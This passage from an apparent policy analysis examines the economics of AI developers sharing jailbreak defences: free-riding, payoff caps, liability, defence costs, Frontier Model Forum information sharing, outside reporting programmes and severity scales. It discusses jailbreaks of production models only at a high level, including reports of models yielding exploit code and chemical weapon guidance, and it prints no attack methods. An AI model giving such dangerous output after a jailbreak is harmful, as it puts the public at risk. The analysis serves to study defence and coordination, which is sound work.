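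Attackers also use several models together. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing tools they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that it had earlier blocked the same person or group that Anthropic had recently reported. If an attack needs more than one model, a good defence at one developer can disrupt the whole attack instead of shifting it to another developer.

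Resold access makes switching hard to observe. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a warning about Chinese companies that copy American models by collecting their outputs. They described a grey market of intermediaries and software that changes routes automatically when a developer blocks one. Copying a model is different from jailbreaking it, but an attacker could use the same kind of intermediary to return to the developer that blocked them.

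No developer can tell from its own records whether the attackers it blocks move to other developers' models. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to improve its classifiers. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out, Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, so attackers who avoid those models do not appear in the data. A better study would compare misuse across several companies before and after one of them strengthened its defences.

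A hypothetical example shows what such a study would need to measure. Suppose a new defence turns away 100 attackers. Of these, 30 give up, 50 succeed with an open-weight model and 20 move to a rival developer, where half succeed. The rival suffers 10 extra incidents, so it gains overall only if something it learned from the first developer prevents more than 10. The public still suffers 60 of the original 100 attacks, but the 50 that used open-weight models do not directly add to the rival's losses. In a game that counts only closed developers' losses, the spillover could therefore be positive even if most attackers went elsewhere.

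### Hidden trackers and visible locks

Research on car theft suggests that whether one person's defence helps or harms others depends on its visibility to attackers. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has one, so thieves can't avoid protected cars. Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, and that owners who bought it received less than 10% of the total benefit. A visible steering lock may instead increase the risk to neighbours' cars, because a thief can choose a car without one.

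A refusal is more like the visible lock, because the attacker sees it at once and can try another model. Account monitoring is more like Lojack, because a user can't tell which conversations a developer will examine or report to the police. If that uncertainty makes criminals more cautious with every closed model, each developer's monitoring also protects the other developers.

The comparison is limited because attackers know that nobody is watching a model they run on their own computers. Hidden monitoring can therefore discourage misuse across closed models while encouraging a move to open ones. Banning an account also prevents less than arresting a car thief, who can't steal cars while in prison. A banned user may open an account with another company the same day, unless the companies share information or the police act.

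### The sum, the weakest and the best

Even when one developer's protection also benefits the others, who provides it depends on how their efforts combine. *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes cases in which everyone's protection depends on the sum of their efforts, the weakest effort or the best one. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies the same distinction to computer systems.

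A shared database of flaws is close to the sum case, because each report that doesn't repeat another adds to what every member knows. Whether an attacker can get a dangerous answer depends on the weakest defence, because only one model needs to provide it. A classifier released for all to use fits the best case, because if two companies release classifiers that do the same job, everyone can use the better one and the other adds little.

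The two developers from the earlier example, with $60 million and $90 million to lose, show how the equilibria differ. Suppose they now choose how much to spend, and each one's chance of an incident is

10/(20 + *X*),

where *X* is the total, the smaller or the larger of their two amounts in millions of dollars, depending on the case. With no spending, the chance is 50%. An extra $1 million of effective protection is worth buying for a developer with loss *G* as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than $1 million, which is true until *X* reaches √(10*G*) − 20. The low-loss developer would therefore pay for protection only up to about $4.5 million, and the high-loss developer up to $10 million.

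The table gives spending and costs in millions of dollars.

| | Low-loss spending | High-loss spending | Chance of incident | Low-loss cost | High-loss cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody protects | 0 | 0 | 50% | 30.0 | 45.0 |
| Sum | 0 | 10 | 33% | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Weakest, at its best equilibrium | 4.5 | 4.5 | 41% | 29.0 | 41.2 |
| Best, if the high-loss developer pays | 0 | 10 | 33% | 20.0 | 40.0 |
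| Best, if the low-loss developer pays | 4.5 | 0 | 41% | 29.0 | 36.7 |

In the sum case, the high-loss developer spends $10 million on defences and the low-loss developer free rides, spending nothing. Total spending of about $18.7 million would minimise their combined costs. Varian reached the same result for players whose cost per unit of effort is constant, where the player with the most to gain relative to its cost provides all the effort.

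A payoff cap does not correct this shortfall. The gap between the two developers' costs is $20 million at the equilibrium, compared with $15 million when nobody protects, because the developer that is already worse off also pays for the defence. If a rule limited the gap to $15 million, total spending still couldn't stay above $10 million, because the high-loss developer would then save money by cutting back, which would also narrow the gap. At best, the cap moves $2.5 million of the existing spending to the low-loss developer. At worst, total spending is only $4.5 million, and both developers are worse off than without the cap, at costs of about $25.4 million and $40.4 million. The high-loss developer would then like to spend more, but doing so would break the cap. Members of a shared flaw database would do better to agree on contributions directly.

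In the weakest case, neither developer free rides. A developer that spends less than the other lowers the protection of both, and one that spends more wastes money. Any equal amount from zero to $4.5 million each is an equilibrium, so the developers may stay at zero only because neither expects the other to start. A credible promise from either one could get both to spend $4.5 million. Their combined cost is lowest when each spends about $7.4 million, but the low-loss developer would have to be paid to go above $4.5 million. Compared with spending $4.5 million each, spending $7.4 million would cost the low-loss developer an extra $0.3 million and save the high-loss developer $1 million, so the high-loss developer could compensate the other and still gain.

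Capping the payoff gap between the two developers could help both if they were stuck spending nothing on defence. A cap of $11 million permits an equilibrium where each spends about $7.3 million and has lower costs than with no protection. But it also permits one where the low-loss developer wastes $4 million on defence while the high-loss developer spends nothing. If the high-loss developer matched the $4 million, both would gain, but the low-loss developer would gain more and the gap would exceed the cap. The cap would work only if the developers also agreed on how much each should spend.

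The weakest-link case is less useful as a guide to developers' choices for two reasons. First, much of the harm from a dangerous answer falls on outsiders, and the developer whose model gave it bears more of the consequences than its rivals do. A developer's loss therefore depends largely on its own defences, unless an incident leads to rules for everyone. Second, the weakest source may be an open-weight model whose developer isn't part of any agreement. If that model can already give the same answer, stronger defences at companies with closed models will not make the answer unavailable.

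Jailbreak defences on closed models can still delay misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's report cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. When a dangerous new ability first appears in closed models, good defences on all of them give governments and other organisations time to prepare before an open model has it too. How much of that time is lost depends on the closed model with the weakest defences.

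A free classifier leads to a different problem, since each developer would like the other to pay for it. If the high-loss developer spends $10 million on one, the low-loss developer has no reason to build a second. But if the low-loss developer has already spent $4.5 million on a weaker version, the high-loss developer bears a cost of $36.7 million by using it and $40 million by building a better one, so it uses the weaker one. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the developers may delay while each waits for the other, or build two classifiers when one would do.

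A cap can make this choice worse too. A $15 million limit on the gap would rule out the equilibrium with the better classifier, because the high-loss developer would pay for it and end up with costs $20 million higher than the other's. The limit would still allow the low-loss developer to provide the weaker classifier, which leaves both with a 41% chance of an incident instead of 33%. If each developer instead paid half of the $10 million for the better classifier, they would keep the stronger protection, and their costs would be $25 million and $35 million, lower for both than when the low-loss developer builds the weaker version alone.

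## How incident losses and defence costs differ between developers

A payoff cap places the heaviest demands on the players with the least to lose, so a regulator would need to know which AI developers those are. Company size does not reliably identify them, because it affects how much a developer could lose, how large a loss it could survive and how many customers share the cost of its defences. Two events in 2026 give some idea of the losses at a very large developer and a small one.

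### Nineteen days without a flagship model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

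The lost sales were probably modest for a company of this size. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, Anthropic said in May that its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion. At that rate, all its products bring in about $2.4 billion in 19 days. The suspension can have cost only a fraction of that, because the older models kept selling and subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22. By July, the run rate was above $65 billion, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, and this rapid growth hides any effect the suspension had.

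Anthropic had more to lose in its planned stock market listing. Semafor pointed out that it is hard to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion while a key product is off the market. FutureSearch forecast the company's value during the suspension and again after the government lifted the order. Its pessimistic estimate rose from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's estimates, not market prices, but they suggest that the order mainly made a very bad outcome more likely.

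Anthropic could afford the interruption. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) cites the company's prospectus, which reports $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so a suspension of many months could have been far more serious. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company told investors government actions could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation.

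It is much less clear that weak defences caused the loss. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models, including some from its competitors, could do the same. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but FAR.AI also failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Semafor reports that Anthropic had dismissed White House concerns about the safeguards, and that this was one of several disputes between them. Bad relations with the government may have mattered as much as the jailbreak.

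In a self-protection game, a player who spends more on protection is less likely to suffer the loss. Here, a developer with some of the best defences in the industry suffered a loss that its less protected rivals escaped. Better defences may still have shortened the suspension. Before the government lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

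### A small developer that went bankrupt

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families had sued the company, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million. The company planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney.

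The lawsuits were only part of the reason for the bankruptcy. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had contributed to its shortage of cash. Law360 reports that the company blamed high development costs. It might therefore have failed without any lawsuits. The lawsuits also concerned what the chatbot said to vulnerable users rather than criminals who had broken through its safeguards, so the case provides little evidence of what a jailbreak would cost a small developer.

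Similar claims may weigh differently on companies of different sizes. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI faced comparable lawsuits, including one over the death of a 16-year-old, for which it denied responsibility. OpenAI has remained in business. The comparison is rough because the sums at stake in the two sets of cases may have been very different.

### When a company cannot pay for the harm it causes

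A company can't lose more than it owns, so if an incident would do more damage than the company could pay for, the threat of paying compensation gives it too little reason to prevent the incident. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, described this in his 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Suppose a jailbreak could do $500 million of damage to outsiders, and the developer would have to compensate them. A defence costing $20 million would lower the chance of this from 15% to 5%. A developer that could pay the full amount would save $50 million in expected compensation, so it would buy the defence. A developer worth only $50 million could pay no more than that, so it would save only $5 million and would not buy the defence. If the jailbreak happened, the victims would bear the remaining $450 million of damage.

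The poorer developer has even less incentive to adopt defences that make an incident less severe. A monitoring system that limited the damage to $200 million would save the richer developer $300 million per incident, but it would save the poorer one nothing, because $200 million would still bankrupt it. If the poorer developer already had a 60% chance of failing for other reasons, its owners would expect to lose only 40% as much from an incident.

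Small companies don't always behave this way. In October 2025, a year before its bankruptcy and as the lawsuits were mounting, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That was a costly precaution for a company selling entertainment. Owners and employees may also care about a company's survival for reasons beyond the value of its assets, such as their careers.

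Larger liability doesn't always lead to more protection either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that developers may avoid documenting the dangers of their models, because the records could later help victims prove negligence. This could give a developer a reason to leave a jailbreak report unanswered. Rich developers would be affected most, because victims have more to gain from suing them.

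Whether a small developer counts as a high-loss player depends on how the regulator measures losses. Suppose an incident would cost a $500 billion company $5 billion and wipe out a $50 million company. The large company would lose 100 times as much in dollars, but only 1% of its value, while the small company would lose 100%. Capping the gap in dollar losses would push the small company to do more, while capping the gap in percentage losses would push the large one to do more.

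The models in earlier sections measure every player's losses and costs in the same abstract unit, so they don't determine whether to compare companies in dollars or percentages. Dollars are better for predicting what companies will spend, since each company compares the price of a defence with the money it expects to save. But a cap on inequality in dollars puts the burden on a company that may not be able to pay for it, while a cap in percentages puts it on the company that can pay but may already be spending far more.

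A large developer may also depend little on AI. A company with a large search or retail business, for example, might lose so little from an order like the one against Fable 5 that it would be the low-loss player in dollars too.

### What it costs to defend a model

Some defence costs are the same however many customers a developer has. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government bodies, private organisations and its own staff then spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The company has since said it is creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes at least five full-time people, which would be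 a very small expense for Anthropic but a sixth of the staff at a start-up with 30 employees.

Other costs rise with use. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, and the newer one adds about 1%. The table applies these rates to two hypothetical developers. It assumes that each also pays for 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, the amount Anthropic did, at $200 an hour.

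| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly computing costs for answering users | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Testing | $0.34 million | $0.34 million |
| Running the older classifiers | $2.37 million | $2.37 billion |
| Running the newer classifiers | $0.1 million | $100 million |
| Testing plus older classifiers, as a share of computing costs | 27.1% | 23.7% |
| Testing plus newer classifiers, as a share of computing costs | 4.4% | 1.0% |

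Both developers save a great deal with the newer classifiers. But relative to computing costs, the small developer's defence costs go from slightly higher than the large developer's to more than four times as high, because testing now makes up most of its bill. As classifiers become cheaper to run, fixed costs such as testing matter more, and these are the costs developers could most easily share.

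Free classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma save a small developer the fixed cost of training its own. The developer still has to run the classifier on every exchange, test whether it works with its own model and decide what to do when someone gets past it. Attackers can also download the same classifier and look for weaknesses in private, which they can't do with one that a developer keeps to itself. A free classifier will therefore probably give a small developer basic protection, but not as much as the best-defended companies have.

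Wrongly refused requests are harder to price. At the 0.05% rate Anthropic measured for its newer classifiers, a developer turns away 500 harmless requests in every million. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked many more requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would be less likely to give access to anything dangerous. The classifier it added to get the suspension lifted also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Those extra flags hurt a developer more if its customers are mostly programmers than if they mostly want help with essays.

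The number of blocked requests may be a poor guide to how much customers mind a restriction. Anthropic estimated that one restriction on Fable 5, aimed at people developing rival AI models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It had not made the restriction visible to users. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make it visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff."

A developer with several models can make a refusal less disruptive. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A developer with only one model cannot do this. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers." A small developer competing on privacy might lose much of its business by doing the same.

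Defence costs affect which developers would protect themselves without a rule. In the two-group game, everyone faced the same burden for a given effort, so the players with the most to lose always did the most. A developer that finds effort twice as burdensome as another does will choose half as much of it for the same potential loss. A small developer may therefore do little because defence is expensive for it, rather than because it has little to lose. A payoff cap would be a poor remedy for that, and making defence cheaper would work better.

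### Why large developers do more, and still too little

Developers also differ in how much their defences affect the industry's overall risk. In the two-group game, a player with potential loss *G* and effort *x* had a cost of *G*(1 − *ax* − *bX*) + *x*²/2, and each player's effort counted equally towards the average *X*. Weighting effort by share of use makes more sense for AI developers, because a safeguard on a model with 100 million users covers more conversations than the same safeguard on a model with 10,000.

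Let *w* be a developer's share of all use. One more unit of effort lowers its own chance of harm by *a* directly and by *bw* through the weighted average. It raises its effort until this benefit equals the extra burden, which gives

*x* = (*a* + *bw*)*G*.

If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, a developer with 40% of use chooses an effort of 0.42*G*, while one with a tiny share chooses 0.30*G*. The large developer makes 40% more effort, even when both would lose the same amount, because it gets more of the benefit from its own contribution to everyone's safety.

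The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that in a group with a common interest, the largest members tend to carry a disproportionate share of the burden, and the small ones benefit at their expense. In this game, a difference in potential losses can reverse the pattern. If the large developer had other businesses and would lose only half as much, its effort would be 0.21, less than the tiny developer's 0.30.

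The next example shows what effect a payoff cap could have. One developer has 40% of use and six others have 10% each, and each of the seven would lose 1 in an incident. The last row gives the efforts that minimise the developers' combined cost.

| | Large developer's effort | Each small developer's effort | Large developer's cost | Each small developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
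| Costs must be equal | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Lowest combined cost | 1.14 | 0.51 | 1.079 | 0.748 |

Without a rule, the large developer is slightly worse off than the small ones, as Olson would expect. A rule that made all costs equal could raise the small developers' effort to match the large one's. Every developer would then gain, but together they would achieve only about a fifth of the possible saving. The same rule would also permit an outcome in which the small developers cut their effort to 0.18 and all seven developers end up with costs of 0.879, which is worse than with no rule.

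The large developer accounts for most of the shortfall in effort. It already does more than anyone else, but its defences protect so many users that it should do nearly three times as much. No rule that limits the gap in costs would bring this about, because the extra effort would leave the large developer much worse off than the others. The small developers could instead pay it to make the extra effort. If each paid 0.05, costs would be about 0.78 for the large developer and 0.80 for each small one. All seven would then have nearly equal costs and be better off than without a rule.

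Low-loss developers' share of use also matters. If a rule raises their effort, each can gain at most (*b*(*n* − *w*)*G*)²/2, where *n* is their combined share of use and *w* the share of each. Six low-loss developers with 10% each could each gain up to 1.1% of their potential loss. Ten with 1% each could each gain at most 0.04%, and a single low-loss developer still could not gain anything. A cap can therefore help everyone only if there are several low-loss developers that together account for much of the industry's use. If the low-loss developers are a few small start-ups, they would have almost no reason to accept a cap.

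However, share of use may be the wrong weight for deliberate misuse, because a little-known model with weak safeguards could attract far more attackers than one would expect from its number of ordinary users. Small developers' efforts would then matter more than they do in this example.

### Economic models of AI companies

Economists have begun to model AI companies' safety decisions directly, though without a payoff cap. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one provider that builds a language model and several competing companies that use it, such as travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency, not the provider, pays for the mistake. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much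 to sell.

The provider's training helps every agency, but its general data are less useful to an agency than data about that agency's own customers. If the provider uses *n* examples and an agency adds *k* of its own, the agency's effective amount of safety data is *k* + *n*^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each agency adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves. Suppose that point is 100 effective examples and ρ is one half. If the provider uses 2,500 examples, they count as 50, and each agency adds another 50. If it uses 6,400, they count as 80, and each agency adds only 20. The agencies' chatbots become safer only once the provider uses more than 10,000 examples.

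Voluntary vaccination had the same problem, since a mandate for some parents led others to stop vaccinating. Here the agencies save money when the provider does more, and one set of training data serves them all. But the provider tends to do too little, because it bargains with each agency separately and receives only part of the value its training creates. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment.

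Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others, so each spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Under Tsoy's formulas, each agency aims for an amount about 53% above the level most profitable for the industry when there are five agencies, their products are moderately similar and the risk halves whenever safety data double. This negative spillover works through customers instead of attackers. It probably matters less for jailbreak defences, because customers choose a chatbot that treats them well but have little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a criminal attack somebody else.

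In the model, companies also invest more in safety when the market is larger, because the same data then prevent more accidents. This is consistent with large developers having more reason to invest in protection, but all the agencies are identical, so the result compares markets of different sizes rather than large and small companies in one market. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only one provider.

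*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) covers the catastrophic case. In its model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

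Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. With few competitors, each expects to gain from AGI, and more resources can make the race safer. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, and more resources then make the race riskier. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

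The study somewhat supports the view that a few well-funded developers would be more careful than many poorly funded ones. It also finds that a company that can convincingly commit to caution may lead its rivals to slow down, which could leave every company better off. A payoff cap would do little in such a race, because the worst outcome harms every company and the problem is not a difference in what they stand to lose.

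Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, extends this reasoning to two competitors. If both would lose the same amount in a catastrophe no matter who caused it, that loss appears in each one's payoff whether it goes first or waits. The size of the loss therefore doesn't affect the decision, and a larger catastrophe does not slow the race. This assumes that the other side will go ahead anyway and that the winner takes nearly everything. If a developer's own caution would noticeably lower the risk, the size of the loss matters again.

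Tan's remedies include sharing the winner's prize and making whoever causes the catastrophe privately liable. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also covers liability, but shows that making a developer pay for all the harm can be excessive. A single developer releases a model at the best time if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. If consumers gain as much as the developer earns, it should pay for half of the harm. Full liability would then make it too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only half of the benefit.

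Both remedies face Shavell's problem if the harm is large enough. Tan calculates that liability for two competitors must reach twice what the catastrophe would cost each of them. Tan argues that the threat of liability can still deter a developer even if nobody could collect the money afterwards. But a developer that would be bankrupt anyway has no reason to fear a larger bill. Half the cost of a $1 trillion disaster would be $500 billion, nearly four times the cash that Anthropic had on hand.

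## How developers share jailbreak defences now

The largest AI developers already exchange information about jailbreaks, but no arrangement among them limits how unequal their payoffs can be. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information about their most capable models. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

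### What the Forum's members exchange

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three kinds of information members can exchange. They can report weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, and threats, such as who is trying to break into a model and how. They can also report capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

A company that receives a report may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. The Forum says it deliberately kept the agreement narrow. If members shared too broadly, useful reports could get lost among trivial ones, and companies withhold information if they fear that sharing it will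 lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which had helped them make their models safer. Members also used the exchange to write guidance and build test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose.

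The Forum has published no figures on how many jailbreaks its members share or how quickly the others fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for such figures in August 2026. Without these figures, nobody outside the Forum can tell whether all six companies contribute or some mostly free-ride on the others' reports.

Members of the same exchange still differ in how strong their defences are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been in the agreement for 16 months when FAR.AI published its test results in July 2026, but Google's model was still far easier to break than the other two. The gap might have been larger without the agreement, but access to shared information was not enough to close it.

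The dispute over Claude Fable 5 raises another doubt, because the researchers who reported the jailbreak worked for Amazon, which, like Anthropic, is a member of the Forum. Anthropic said that only "verbal evidence" supported the allegation, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. It isn't clear from public accounts whether Amazon used the Forum's channel. If it did, the two companies still failed to agree on how serious the problem was before the government stepped in.

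### Cooperation against copying

In April 2026, Forum members OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet (Google's parent company) said they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked attempts to copy their models by collecting the models' outputs. All three had been targets of such attempts. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) points out that many leading Chinese models are free or cost less than American ones, so copying threatens the three companies' sales.

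A developer has a stronger selfish reason to warn its rivals about copying than about jailbreaks. Suppose writing a warning costs $50,000 in staff time. A warning about copying lowers by one percentage point the chance that a copied model will take $20 million in sales from each of two developers. This reduces the sender's own expected losses by $200,000, so it would send the warning even if it expected nothing in return.

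Now suppose that a jailbreak warning lowers the chance of an incident by one percentage point. The incident would cost the recipient $20 million and, by damaging the industry's reputation, cost the sender $2 million. The sender gains $20,000 from giving the warning, which is less than the warning's $50,000 cost. But if the recipient sends back an equally useful report, each developer spends $50,000 and gains $220,000. Selfish companies can therefore keep exchanging jailbreak reports as long as each expects the others to stop sharing if it stops.

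The record fits this reasoning only loosely. Forum members had been exchanging jailbreaks for months before the three companies announced their plan against copying, so they sometimes cooperate when their own sales are not directly at risk. They also don't all have the same stake in stopping jailbreaks, as the order against Fable 5 showed. The April announcement was only a plan, and the companies have not published results that would allow a comparison. The difference in motive is a reason to expect developers to put more effort into stopping copying than into stopping jailbreaks, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

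### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Many jailbreaks come from independent researchers, who often have nowhere to report them. The table shows the options that Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026.

| Developer | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paid programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Only accepted researchers, who must sign a confidentiality agreement |
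| Anthropic | Paid programme for the same kinds of weapons | Only accepted researchers, who must sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form inside the product | No way to describe the method and no promise of a response |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | General email address for safety | No published process |
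| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws | None |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply.

Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so they don't belong in a system designed for ordinary security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, it would benefit from hearing about a serious jailbreak early. A feedback button on a single answer is a poor way to explain a method that works across hundreds of requests.

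The confidentiality terms cause a different problem, because they may stop researchers from warning other affected developers. Under Anthropic's paid programme, a researcher needs permission to discuss any jailbreak outside the programme, even one the company has already fixed. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. Some secrecy is necessary, since criminals could use a jailbreak published before the fix, but these terms have no end date.

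Strict terms may also put off the people who are best at finding jailbreaks. When OpenAI offered payments for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the confidentiality agreement. Others who dislike the terms publish their findings on social media instead. Anthropic has warned that if researchers have no legitimate and well-paid way to report jailbreaks, some may sell them on the black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave look for jailbreaks professionally, so they know the system well but would also benefit from better terms.

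Anthropic's newer cyber programme avoids most of these restrictions. Researchers can publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from Anthropic's weapons programme to outside pressure, because the cyber programme opened after the government's order gave Anthropic an urgent reason to show that it handled such reports well. Their explanation is plausible and fits the idea that developers share more when their own business is at risk. But the programmes may also differ because security researchers have decades of experience in publishing software flaws safely, while details of a biological jailbreak could remain dangerous for much longer.

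### How serious is a jailbreak?

Each developer grades the severity of the jailbreaks that outsiders report to it, usually by criteria it doesn't publish. Companies like to say that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade a jailbreak as minor. Different standards also make sharing less useful, because one company may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another considers it unimportant.

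In July 2026, soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic said developers and governments needed a consistent way to discuss how dangerous a particular jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies working with Anthropic on the scale.

The scale runs from CJS-0, which is for information only, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grader scores four things:

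- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how easily someone who knows the method can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find the method

The total score determines the level, except that a jailbreak that offers no advantage over existing tools is always CJS-0. The grader may then raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. This prevents a company from reducing a high rating afterwards, although it can still choose low scores at the start.

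Anthropic illustrates the first test with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can already detect the flaw.

This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but it makes a developer's score depend on its rivals' models. If a widely available model already gives attackers the same help, a jailbreak that gets that help from another model adds little danger and scores low. Anthropic used the same argument to play down the Fable 5 jailbreak. If developers used the scale to decide which jailbreaks to fix, each could leave a flaw open because the others had, and the help would stay available from all of their models.

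CNAS proposes a similar scale for government use, based on how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. The scale also distinguishes jailbreaks that work only for a single exchange from those that work throughout a long task the model carries out by itself. This distinction matters more as people use models as agents.

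In November 2026, the Forum proposed a rating system too. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it rates a jailbreak by what an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to use. The system resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. A scale from an industry body is more likely to become a common standard than one company's draft. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want independent experts to hear appeals against a developer's grade, and a shared scale doesn't provide for appeals if each company still grades jailbreaks of its own models.

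### One report for every affected developer

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on a dozen models may have to report it a dozen times. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms could take a day or more. The conference paper *FLARE-AI*, based on a study of 12 reporting systems, adds that the organisations receiving these reports rarely share them with each other.

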